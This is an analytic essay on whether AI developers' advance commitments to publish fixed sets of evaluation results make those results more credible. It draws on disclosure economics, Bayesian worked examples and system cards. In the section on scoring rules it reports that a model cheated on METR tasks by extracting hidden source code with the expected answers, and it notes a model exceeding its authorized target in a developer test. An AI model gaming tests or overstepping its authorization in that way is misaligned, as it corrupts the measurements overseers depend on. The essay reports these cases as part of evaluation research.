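# Committing in advance to publish evaluation results, and whether observers believe them more

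## What a commitment to fixed publication is, and how an observer should read a report

A company that builds an AI model normally tests it before release and then publishes some of the results. A commitment to fixed publication is a promise, made before the results are known, to publish a specified set of results whatever they turn out to be.

Suppose a developer runs fifty tests on a new model and publishes five, all of them passes. It may have publicly named those five before testing, or picked them after seeing all fifty scores. The published results could be identical either way. Economists who study disclosure disagree about how much this difference matters and whether a promise made in advance is the right way to deal with it.

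The *sender* holds the results and reports on them, and the *observer* reads the report and forms a belief or makes a decision (economics papers mostly say "receiver"). Under *fixed disclosure*, the sender commits, before it knows the results, to publish a stated set of them whatever they show. Under *discretionary disclosure*, it sees the results first and then decides which to publish and how to describe them. Discretionary disclosure seems to be common in AI. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper on cheap daily testing of language models, says that evaluation is largely done in private and that providers often publish selectively.

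### Where AI test results appear

An AI evaluation consists of some tasks or questions, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a rule for scoring the model's responses. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks that different parties can run on different models. An evaluation usually produces a single number, which means little on its own. A score of 60% on a virology test could be alarming or trivial, depending on what human virologists score and whether the questions were multiple choice.

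Most of the numbers that matter for safety appear first in a *system card*, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, usually at release. (Some companies say "model card", and researchers often say "model report".) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 opens by promising results from "a wide variety of pre-deployment evaluations". This ordinary wording leaves open how many other evaluations the company ran. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) condenses its cards into short highlights, which can add a second round of selection. Developers also report results in launch posts. In its post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model never went beyond its authorized target on a test OpenAI had built itself, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time.

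Other results come from outside the company, from benchmark owners who keep leaderboards (public tables of scores) and from independent evaluators who write reports. Evaluators differ in how independent they are, so an observer reading an external result still has to ask who could have blocked it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR says that the review was about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, does not let developers redact unfavourable findings and publishes its own report alongside the company's.

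Observers usually have no second source to check a reported result against. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered roughly 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that, for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

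### Three things a sender can fix in advance

The simplest commitment covers which tests the sender will publish. The developer in the opening case names five in advance, so it can no longer replace a bad result with a better one from the other forty-five. The sender need not publish every detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), makes openness the default but would have evaluators withhold hazardous questions, attack methods and test items that could leak into training data. A committed sender can also name those exclusions in advance.

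A sender can also fix *how it will run the tests*: the model version, the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rule. These choices can change a score by more than the difference between two generations of models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, at six levels of reasoning effort and under two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can carry over from one step to the next. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% under one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. A developer that had promised only to publish "our ARC-AGI-3 score" could have kept that promise by publishing any of the twelve. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*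 (2026) made a similar point about the company's previous model.

The scoring rule matters just as much. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, which is its standard rule. It is 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none robust. But because it had a standard rule, a reader can tell which figure it would normally have reported.

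Even a test's answer format can change the conclusion a reader draws. OpenAI's system card for its o3 model used a virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, in which the model must find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The same named test therefore supports both "no improvement" and "a clear improvement". OpenAI may well have done nothing wrong, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out. Results can also depend on which version of a model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations, with extra safeguards in Fable against certain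 biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a biology score for one may be a poor guide to the other.

The sender's remaining choice is *how and when to report*, which covers the wording, the comparisons and the date. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological scores with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared the same scores with those of human experts, and the model came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. A report can also change after publication. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a corrected score and a reworded commitment within days of publication. Those edits look harmless, and Anthropic dated them. A sender that has fixed neither a date nor a version could make larger edits, or publish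 an awkward result a month after launch.

Fixing one of these in advance does little to constrain the others. The developer that named its five tests can still run each one several ways, keep the best run, and choose which rival to compare itself with in the chart.

### What a full report contains

The most detailed attempt to say what a report should include is STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

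- what threat the test bears on, and what scores would count for or against a dangerous capability
- how many items the test has, and how people or models graded the answers
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, prompts and tools
- the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions
- how human experts did, or another point of comparison
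- how the developer got from the scores to its conclusion about risk.

Two of STREAM's criteria directly concern commitment. For full credit on the first, a developer must say whether it set its threshold scores before or after running the test. In the paper's invented example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. For the second, which covers falsification, the developer states what results would have changed its conclusion and whether it had lodged that statement beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. Reed and colleagues checked three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM and found no concrete conditions of this kind in any of them. They recommend that developers publish an indicative set of conditions in advance, but don't think the set has to be binding, because it is still unsettled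 how these tests should be interpreted.

STREAM applies to the tests that appear in a report. To get full marks, a developer must mention other important evidence behind its risk judgement, but no criterion requires it to list the tests it ran but left out. A report on five tests out of fifty could therefore score very well. A developer can report each result fully without fixing in advance which results it will publish, or fix the set and report each result poorly.

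### Bayes' rule for reports

How should an observer read the five passes? Let $G$ mean that the model is safe enough, $B$ that it isn't, and $r$ the report. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

$$\frac{P(G \mid r)}{P(B \mid r)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(r \mid G, \text{rule})}{P(r \mid B, \text{rule})}$$

The left side is the odds after reading the report. The first fraction on the right is the odds before reading it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the report should change the observer's odds. The "rule" is the sender's way of reporting, and the later analysis depends on including it. The likelihood is the probability of *seeing this report* under that rule, which usually differs from the probability of the test result alone.

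Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes any given test 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, and the tests are independent. If the developer named its five tests beforehand, a safe model passes all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and an unsafe one with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. An observer who started at even odds and sees five passes should therefore end at 243 to 1 that the model is safe.

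Now let the developer pick its five from fifty. An unsafe model passes fifteen tests on average, and it has at least five passes to show more than 99.9% of the time. A safe model practically always does too. Both kinds of model lead to the same report, the ratio is about 1, and the observer should stay at even odds. (Real tests overlap heavily, so nobody should expect a ratio like 243 from five of them.)

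Unlike the other developer, the committed one also risks having to publish a mildly unfavorable result. On these figures, three passes and two failures would multiply the odds by about 0.55.

Often the observer doesn't know the developer's publication rule and has to average over the possibilities. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the developer selected the five passes it reported, the ratio falls from 243 to about 48. If the chance is one in two, it falls to about 1.6. These figures hold only if the rule is unrelated to the model's quality. If developers with weak models are more likely to avoid committing, the choice of rule is also evidence about the model.

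There are three ways for a discretionary sender to shape a report without inventing any numbers.

*Concealment* is publishing fewer results than one could. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. An observer who knows there were three trials can treat the two omissions as part of the report and ask how likely the team would be to withhold those results if they were good.

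*Selection* is publishing the most favourable results from a larger pool. It overlaps with concealment, but here the report can look complete. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind Llama 4 used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. A table made that way has no blanks, and the observer can't tell how many results each number was chosen from.

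*Framing* is presenting accurate results so that they suggest more than they support. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, a comparison of its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had included the comparison without mentioning this. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gap.

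### Where the four views part

In theory, a sender doesn't need to commit to publishing if observers know that it has results and cannot fake them. Observers will read silence as bad news, so every sender except the worst will publish (economists call this unraveling). This depends on observers knowing what results exist, and on real people inferring that silence means bad news.

A second view is that results deserve more belief when the sender names the set in advance, because the sender can then no longer pick from an unseen pool. Observers may not believe the results more, however, since those who never discounted hand-picked results have little reason to trust a committed sender more.

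According to the third view, commitment serves whoever chooses the tests. A sender that chooses them in advance can select tests its model is likely to pass, or tests that sound demanding but reveal little. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates developers competing on benchmarks, concludes that no suite of benchmarks is neutral. Assessing this view requires knowing who draws up the list and whether a list fixed today will still be informative to observers once the models have changed.

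The fourth view is that observers should trust a commitment only as far as it is enforced. A one-in-a-hundred doubt about the sender's word caused the drop from 243 to 48, and the doubt may be much larger with AI developers. The right amount of doubt depends on how often senders who make such promises keep them, and on what happens to those who don't.

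## The view that no commitment is needed because silence counts against the sender

Some economists would argue that the developer with fifty tests doesn't need to commit in advance, because readers' suspicion of silence will lead it to publish every result anyway. Grossman and Hart (1980) made an early version of this argument about company takeovers in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*. Grossman (1981) generalised it to any seller who knows more than the buyer about a product, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Milgrom (1981) extended it to a salesman with several pieces of evidence, in *Good News and Bad News*.

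### Working down from 10

Suppose a developer has a safety score between 1 and 10, and outsiders think every score equally likely. The developer wants them to believe the score is as high as possible. It can publish the score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one.

If outsiders expected every developer to stay silent, they would value a silent one at the average score, 5.5. A developer with a 10 would then rather publish. Once outsiders realise this, silence means a score from 1 to 9, which averages 5, so a developer with a 9 publishes too. Silence now averages 4.5, so a developer with an 8 publishes. By the same reasoning, so do developers with a 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a developer with a 2 publishes. Silence now means a score of 1, and a developer with a 1 is treated the same whether or not it publishes.

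Outsiders don't need to watch any of this happen. Grossman stresses that the buyers in his model have no experience of the seller. They only consider which sellers would gain by saying nothing.

Vague statements unravel in the same way. In Grossman's example, a seller of boxed apples says a box holds "at least six". A buyer should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A developer that reports only that its model "met our internal threshold" should expect readers to assume it barely did.

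In the general proof, suppose a good seller and a bad one make the same report. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay a price between the two values. The good seller could get more by revealing its exact quality, so it won't make that report. Milgrom gets the same result by averaging. No salesman accepts an estimate lower than his full evidence would earn him, and buyers' estimates have to be right on average, so no salesman can get a higher one either.

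Grossman applies his argument to a hard case, a monopolist that will never deal with these buyers again. Neither competition nor reputation pushes this seller towards honesty, yet it still discloses everything. He concludes that when disclosure is free, a law requiring it serves no useful purpose. Such a law may even do harm, since sellers who fear lawsuits will overwhelm buyers with irrelevant facts. On this argument, a promise to publish looks equally redundant, because a developer with a 3 would have published it anyway.

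Grossman also covers sellers who can't prove their quality at a reasonable cost but can offer a warranty instead. If a product is worth \$100 to the buyer when it works and \$40 when it breaks, a warranty that pays \$60 on breakdown leaves the buyer indifferent to its quality. A seller who offers a smaller warranty must expect to gain from doing so, and in Grossman's model that gain can come only at the buyer's expense, so the buyer should refuse. Such a warranty would be hard to offer for AI, because the people a model harms may not be its customers and the damage may exceed what the developer can pay. Grossman's basic model also assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but users strongly influence what an AI model does.

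### What the argument assumes

The developer with the 2 publishes only if several things are true:

- The sender can't publish false evidence.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Observers know that the sender has a result.
- Observers assume the worst about anything the sender leaves out.
- Observers know which results the sender would like them to believe.

Grossman and Milgrom both acknowledge that their results rely on strong assumptions. Grossman says that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly and tells readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution". Milgrom describes his buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism" and notes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that making the number of pieces of evidence random and impossible to verify would remove this assumption, but he doesn't pursue the idea.

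### When the sender may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why company managers often seem to hold back information that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through the model and Jung and Kwon's 1988 development of it.

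Suppose now that the score is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that there is an 80% chance that the developer has a score at all. A developer without one can't prove that it has none. If every developer with a score published it, only developers without one would be silent, and outsiders would value a silent developer at 0.5, the overall average. But then every developer with a score below 0.5 would hide it. Outsiders would then value a silent developer at only 0.33, so developers with scores between 0.33 and 0.5 would go back to publishing. Another round brings this value to about 0.31, where it settles.

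To find that point exactly, write $p$ for the probability that a result exists and $T$ for the lowest score that a developer will publish. At $T$ the developer is indifferent, so $T$ must equal the value of silence:

$$T = \frac{(1-p)\times\frac{1}{2} \;+\; pT\times\frac{T}{2}}{(1-p) + pT}$$

The denominator is the probability of silence. A developer is silent either because it has no result, with probability $1-p$ and an average quality of ½, or because it is hiding one, with probability $pT$ and an average of $T/2$. Rearranging gives $pT^2 + 2(1-p)T - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

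$$T = \frac{\sqrt{1-p} - (1-p)}{p}$$

With $p = 0.8$ this is about 0.31. Because scores are uniform, $T$ is also the share of existing results that developers hide.

| Chance that a result exists | Scores hidden | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.41 | 29% |
| 80% | below 0.31 | 55% |
| 95% | below 0.18 | 78% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 90% |

Even a small doubt about whether a result exists lets a developer hide many bad results. When outsiders are 99% sure that the developer has a score, the developer can still hide the worst 9% of scores.

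In this model, outsiders' estimate of 0.31 for a silent developer is correct on average, but they can't tell which silent developers have no result and which are withholding one. This hurts a developer with no result, because its expected quality is 0.5 and outsiders treat it as 0.31. It would gain from any credible way of showing that it never ran the test.

### When publishing costs something

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith also describes, everyone again knows that the sender has a result, but publishing it costs the sender $c$. The cost might be the work of verifying the result or the harm from telling competitors about it.

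If developers publish only scores above $T$, outsiders value silence at $T/2$. A developer at exactly $T$ gets $T - c$ from publishing, where $c$ is the cost of publishing, so $T - c = T/2$ and $T = 2c$. With a cost of 0.1, every score below 0.2 stays hidden. A developer with 0.15 would net 0.05 by publishing, whereas outsiders value its silence at 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes anything. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that senders withhold less when the evidence is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more.

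This model also gives a sender a reason to commit to silence. Outsiders' valuations average 0.5 under any policy, so over many products the sender pays to publish and gains nothing. With a cost of 0.1, it publishes 80% of the time and loses 0.08 on average. Smith notes that such a firm would prefer to bind itself in advance never to disclose. Without a binding commitment, it will want to publish each time it gets a high score. *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia's (2001) survey of these models, distinguishes the choice a sender makes after seeing its information from the arrangement it would prefer beforehand, and in this example the two conflict. Society may want more disclosure than either produces, since information that is costly for the firm to publish may be useful to others.

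### How well an AI developer fits

False evidence is probably the smaller problem. A developer that invented a score would risk exposure by its own staff or by anyone who reran the test. But Reuel and colleagues found that results are rarely reported a second time, so the assumption that published scores are true rests largely on developers' fear of getting caught. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that a threat to punish lying requires someone who can check, and that checking takes resources.

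*The cost of publishing* depends on what the developer publishes. It is close to zero for one more number in a system card. But explaining how a model helped with a dangerous biological task could help an attacker, and describing an unusual training result could help a competitor. Verrecchia's model assumes the cost is the same for every score, an assumption that Smith says is commonly criticized. For hazardous capabilities, the cost may well be highest when the result is most alarming, which gives the developer a respectable reason for silence when outsiders most want to know. That reason justifies withholding the questions and methods much more than it justifies withholding the score.

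The most doubtful assumption behind unraveling is that outsiders know a result exists. If a developer has reported a famous public benchmark for each of its last few models and leaves it out this time, outsiders can be almost certain that the developer has the score. This case is near the bottom row of the table, and leaving the score out should look bad. Outsiders can be less sure that a result exists for an expensive laboratory study, because the developer might well have skipped it.

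In both of those cases outsiders at least know what to look for. If a developer designed a test itself and never mentioned it, outsiders can't tell that a result is missing. "Not tested" and "not published" look the same in a system card, and STREAM doesn't require a list of unreported tests. Grossman says in a footnote that his theorem covers specific facts that a buyer can ask about, and that broad disclosure laws appear to help when the buyer has no idea what to ask. Someone reading about a new AI model often doesn't know what to ask either.

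Unraveling also requires observers to agree on what counts as a bad result. A high virology score may attract a drug company and worry a regulator. If the developer doesn't publish the score, the drug company may suspect that it was low and the regulator that it was high. Developers may also withhold good results to avoid attracting competitors. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which firms sometimes publish only middling results. Silence in that model could mean very good or very bad news, so assuming the worst is no longer the obvious response.

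In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers work out the sender's motives perfectly, but the experimental subjects of Farina and colleagues were too optimistic about evidence the sender had withheld. Policymakers and professional evaluators may be more sceptical than those subjects, but they can't be suspicious of missing evidence unless they know that something is missing.

### Publishing a list of the tests

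Defenders of voluntary disclosure have a good reply to the problem of hidden tests. The developer could publish a list of every test it ran without promising anything about the results. Observers would then be certain that a result existed for each missing score, and the range of results that go undisclosed in Dye's model would disappear.

If readers had a list of all fifty tests in the opening example, they could count every unpublished result as a failure. A developer that published only five passes would then look worse than one with a typical unsafe model, which passes about 15. Developers of both safe and unsafe models would therefore publish all their passes, and readers would learn the true totals. This works as long as the developer has room to publish everything. Milgrom shows that if readers will look at only five results, the sender can pick its best five even when readers know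 how many it has.

It also helps if outsiders only sometimes learn whether a score exists. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studies investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information, and shows that the firm hides less as they become likelier to find out. Dye's investors bid for the firm in an auction, but a simpler calculation gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the 80% case, suppose that outsiders have an even chance of learning whether a score exists. If they learn that a developer is hiding a score, they value it at $T/2$. The threshold then falls from 0.31 to about 0.21, or to about 0.07 if the chance of discovery is 90%. Outside evaluators could raise that chance just by announcing which models they have tested, even if their contracts keep the scores confidential.

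The list would have to include runs as well as test names, since one test can yield a dozen scores. A list might also discourage testing, because a developer that expects a bad score can avoid a suspicious blank by not running the test. Readers could at least see that the developer hadn't run it, which most system cards don't show now.

The harder problem is that the list is itself a disclosure, and the developer can leave tests off it. Unraveling puts pressure on a developer to publish *some* list, since any developer could easily write one and refusing would look bad, but not to include a test that nobody outside has heard of. Readers would need to be able to verify that the list included every test, just as Milgrom's buyer could verify that the salesman had reported everything.

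An auditor with access to the developer's test logs could do that. The developer could also give the list to an outsider before testing and register any additions before running them, although someone would still have to detect unregistered runs. Registering tests is a commitment made before the results are known, but it is much less demanding than fixed disclosure because the developer has to reveal only which tests it ran and can still withhold any score.

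## The view that fixing the set in advance makes results more believable

Even with a public list of tests, a developer can show readers only its best five results out of fifty. The second view is that it should name the five before running them. One argument for this is that a result proves more when nobody could have hand-picked it. The other is that a developer's willingness to be bound is evidence of what sort of developer it is.

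### The same top grade from one test or fifty

In the general form of Milgrom's model, the sender has $N$ results and can publish up to $K$ of them. Farina and colleagues, whose experiment uses a version of this model, prove that it has an equilibrium in which the sender publishes its $K$ best results and observers take this selection into account. The sender may leave out results with the lowest possible grade, but this doesn't change what observers believe, because if the sender publishes fewer than $K$ results, observers assume the missing ones have that grade. The sender has no room to select when $K = N$, and can be more selective as $N$ grows for a fixed $K$.

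Suppose each test gives a grade from A to D. The grade probabilities here are the ones in the experiment:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Bad system | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

Observers start at even odds that the system is good. If the developer named a single test in advance and the system gets an A on it, observers should put the probability that it is good at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%.

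Now suppose the developer runs $N$ tests and shows the best one. It can show an A unless every test came out lower, which happens with probability $0.55^N$ for a good system and $0.9^N$ for a bad one. So an observer who sees an A should believe

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{A}) = \frac{1-0.55^N}{(1-0.55^N)+(1-0.9^N)}$$

With ten tests, a good system gets at least one A 99.7% of the time and a bad system 65% of the time, so the probability that a system with an A is good is 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.651), or about 60%. With fifty tests, a good system almost always gets at least one A and a bad one does 99.5% of the time, so the probability falls to about 50%, which is where the observer started.

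Selection also hurts developers with good systems. If a developer with a good system shows one test named in advance, observers' belief that the system is good will average 61% over the four possible grades, compared with 50% if it shows the best of fifty. For a developer with a bad system, the averages are 39% and 50%. The developer with the good system would therefore like observers to know that it didn't choose the test afterwards. Saying so won't help, since a developer with a bad system can say the same.

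### Why a bigger pool can tell observers more

Adding tests to the pool does not always make the published result less useful. Farina and colleagues measure *informativeness* as the correlation between the truth and the action the observer takes after the report. It is 0 if observers learn nothing and 1 if they always learn the truth. When the sender shows one grade, their model predicts 0.48 for a single test, 0.45 for the best of ten and 0.05 for the best of fifty. The same formula gives 0.55 for the best of two and 0.59 for the best of four, so an observer who can see only one grade learns more from the best of four than from a test named in advance.

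The reason is that the lower grades become more revealing. This is what an observer should believe after each grade:

| Best grade shown | One test | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 73% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 56% | 17% | 0.8% | about 0% |
| C | 44% | 4% | about 0% | about 0% |
| D | 18% | 0.2% | about 0% | about 0% |

A B on a single test is mildly good news. But if a B is the best result a developer can find among ten tests, the system is almost certainly bad, because a good system would have earned an A on at least one. Farina and colleagues call this the revelation effect. It competes with what they call the imitation effect, where more tests give bad systems more chances at an A. With four tests, about a third of bad systems get an A, and the other two thirds can be identified because they have none to show. With fifty tests, only one bad system in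 200 has no A, so an A is almost no evidence that a system is good.

The same thing happens when a developer can report three grades. Predicted informativeness is 0.70 for three tests named in advance, 0.85 for the best three of ten and 0.24 for the best three of fifty. If observers knew that the developer had run exactly ten tests, making it name three beforehand would leave them less informed. Making it publish more of the ten would always help, because anyone who sees the best five also sees the best three. A promise to publish more results is therefore safer for observers than a promise to choose from fewer.

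All of these figures assume that observers know $N$. An observer who thinks the developer ran one test when it ran ten will end up at 82% after an A, instead of the correct 60%. A suspicious observer who thinks it equally likely that an A came from one test or from the best of fifty should end up at 57%, which gives a developer that ran only one test much less credit than it deserves. Naming the tests in advance can fix both errors, provided that observers can check when the developer named them.

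### Limiting the choice without abolishing it

Economists studied limits on selection well before this experiment. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, ask whether a sender who can prove only some of what it knows should be free to choose which part. They show that under certain circumstances, rules that limit the choice make disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions. In the model, as Antic and Chakraborty (2022) describe it in *Selected Facts*, the sender has several good-or-bad signals and can reveal only one. The receiver may do best to put the signals in an arbitrary order, so that if the sender reveals the third, the receiver concludes that the first and second were bad.

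A small example shows why an order helps. Suppose a model takes two tests and has an independent 50% chance of passing each. Its quality is the number of tests it passes, and the developer can show one result.

- If the developer chooses freely, it shows a pass whenever it has one. Observers who see a pass estimate 1.33 passes on average, and otherwise they estimate 0. Their average squared error is 0.17.
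- If the developer must show test 1, observers estimate 1.5 after a pass and 0.5 after a failure. The error is 0.25.
- If observers expect test 1 to come first, a pass on test 1 means 1.5, a pass on test 2 means exactly 1 (because test 1 must have failed), and no pass means 0. The error is 0.125.

The developer follows the order without anyone enforcing a promise, because a pass on test 1 earns it a better estimate than a pass on test 2. But the strictest rule, which fixes one test and ignores the other, does worst of the three here because it discards everything the developer knows about test 2. Fixing a small set loses a lot of information when each test measures something different.

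For AI, this suggests a weaker alternative to a binding commitment: an agreed order for reporting results. If readers agreed that a virology test should come first among biological tests, a developer that reported a different one first would in effect be admitting to a poor virology result. However, someone would have to decide the order, and readers would have to agree on it.

### When the best score is better evidence than a random one

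*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) presents the strongest theoretical challenge to fixed sets. It finds that whether an evaluator learns more from the highest results in a larger pool or from the same number of random ones depends on how luck affects the scores.

Suppose a score is true ability plus luck, and that luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above true ability on average, but an evaluator who knows there were ten runs can subtract the 1.5. The best of ten is then a more precise measurement than one random run, because its standard deviation is only about 0.59.

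Luck might instead follow an exponential distribution, in which most runs get a small boost and a few get a very large one. Selection then makes the evidence worse, because the standard deviation rises from 1 for a single run to about 1.24 for the best of ten. The Gumbel distribution falls between these cases, since picking the best of $k$ runs raises the score by $\log k$ and leaves the spread unchanged.

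In general, whether a larger pool helps an evaluator who sees one score depends on the upper tail of the distribution of luck. If $F(\varepsilon)$ is the probability that luck is below $\varepsilon$, a larger pool helps when $\log(-\log F)$ is concave and hurts when it is convex. Roughly, selection helps when extreme good luck is rarer than under the Gumbel distribution, because the best runs then bunch together and mostly reflect ability. With a thicker tail, the best run mostly reflects extreme luck.

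If luck follows a bell curve, an evaluator who sees the best score from an ever larger pool eventually learns the system's true ability exactly. In the example with grades, observers eventually learn nothing from the best grade as the pool grows. Both results are correct, and they differ because grades have a ceiling at A, so good and bad systems end up showing the same grade. Without a ceiling, the better system's best score stays ahead.

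So Di Tillio and colleagues' good news for selection needs several conditions:

- The evaluator knows how many runs there were.
- The runs are repeated draws from the same distribution, like reruns of one test.
- Scores have no common maximum that good and bad systems both reach.
- Very large strokes of luck are rare.

AI evaluations often don't meet these conditions. Observers rarely know how many runs there were, and scores from fifty different tests aren't fifty draws from one distribution. Many benchmarks cap scores at 100%, and strong models can cluster near the top. Cheating can also make very high scores more common. If successful cheating counts as success, as in METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer that picks the best of several runs might mainly be picking the run with the most cheating.

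How a score is selected also matters. If luck in the scores follows a bell curve, an evaluator benefits from seeing the highest of ten scores but is harmed by seeing a score only because it cleared some bar. A developer that reruns a test until a run scores above 80% and then publishes that run is using the harmful method, even though its table could look the same as one reporting the best of ten runs.

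Di Tillio and colleagues also show that the highest score and the lowest score can't both be worse evidence than a random run. A random run is equivalent to making two runs and tossing a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower score. Telling the evaluator which one was shown can't make the evidence worse, but it would have to if known highs and known lows were both worse than a random run. If luck is exponentially distributed, for instance, the lowest of ten runs has a standard deviation one-tenth that of a single run. A developer could promise in advance to run a test ten times and publish the lowest score, which would be fixed disclosure just as much as promising to publish one particular run.

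Another argument for leaving the sender some choice is that being able to pick its best result gives it a reason to run more tests, since each one is another chance at a good score. In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, this extra testing can benefit the evaluator, who has to read only a few results. A developer committed to publishing a single run has less reason to do a second.

I think the practical lesson is narrower than it first looks.

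Selection helps evaluators when they know the selection rule, and a developer can announce that rule beforehand (for example, "the best of ten runs at these settings"). The result is therefore mostly about what a developer should commit to, and gives little support to choosing after seeing the scores.

### Extra results and shared losses

A developer that publishes its five named tests can still add favourable results from tests it never named. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that can run further experiments after its public one and disclose them selectively, while the receiver doesn't know how many it can run. The sender does worse in every equilibrium than it would with full commitment if the receiver is uncertain enough about that number and the sender could gain from selective disclosure even after running the public experiment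 that would otherwise suit it best. A developer may therefore want to rule out extra results, or at least publish them separately from the named set. Otherwise, even a developer that ran only the five named tests and passed them all may be suspected of trying others and leaving out scores it disliked.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who wants an evaluator to approve a treatment. When the evaluator's loss from approving a bad treatment is large enough, the evaluator is worse off if the researcher runs several experiments and chooses afterwards which to report. In some situations that involve manipulation, the researcher is worse off too, because the evaluator becomes so wary. Both would then gain from strict procedures that credibly prevent the manipulation.

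The same paper recounts a wager that Jan Baptiste van Helmont, a 17th-century physician, proposed to doctors who believed in bloodletting. They would take 200 or 500 poor patients and divide them in half by casting lots. Each side would treat one half in its own way, and they would count the funerals. Each side would also deposit 300 florins. There is no sign that anyone accepted. Casting lots would have stopped either side from picking the healthier patients, and a doctor who privately doubted his own treatment would have been foolish to put down the deposit.

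### Volunteering as a signal

The deposit is what economists call a signal. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't see how able a job applicant is, but education is easier for able applicants. If the difference in difficulty is large enough, only able applicants get the education, and employers can infer ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

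A promise to publish can work in the same way, because it costs more to a developer that expects to fail. Suppose a published pass is worth 10 to a developer, a published failure costs it 15, and staying unbound gives it 0. A careful developer passes 80% of the time and a careless one 30%. Their expected gains from binding themselves are:

$$\text{careful: } 0.8\times10 - 0.2\times15 = 5$$

$$\text{careless: } 0.3\times10 - 0.7\times15 = -7.5$$

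The careful developer volunteers and the careless one doesn't. Observers can tell them apart before either has published a result.

If the penalty for failing is only 4, the careful developer expects to gain 7.2 and the careless one 0.2, so both volunteer and the promise no longer distinguishes them. A penalty above 40 would deter even the careful developer. The signal therefore works only when the penalty is between about 4.3 and 40.

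The argument from selection holds even when the argument from signalling fails, because results are informative even if both careful and careless developers volunteer. If an observer starts at even odds that a developer is careful, a pass raises that belief to 73% and a failure lowers it to 22%.

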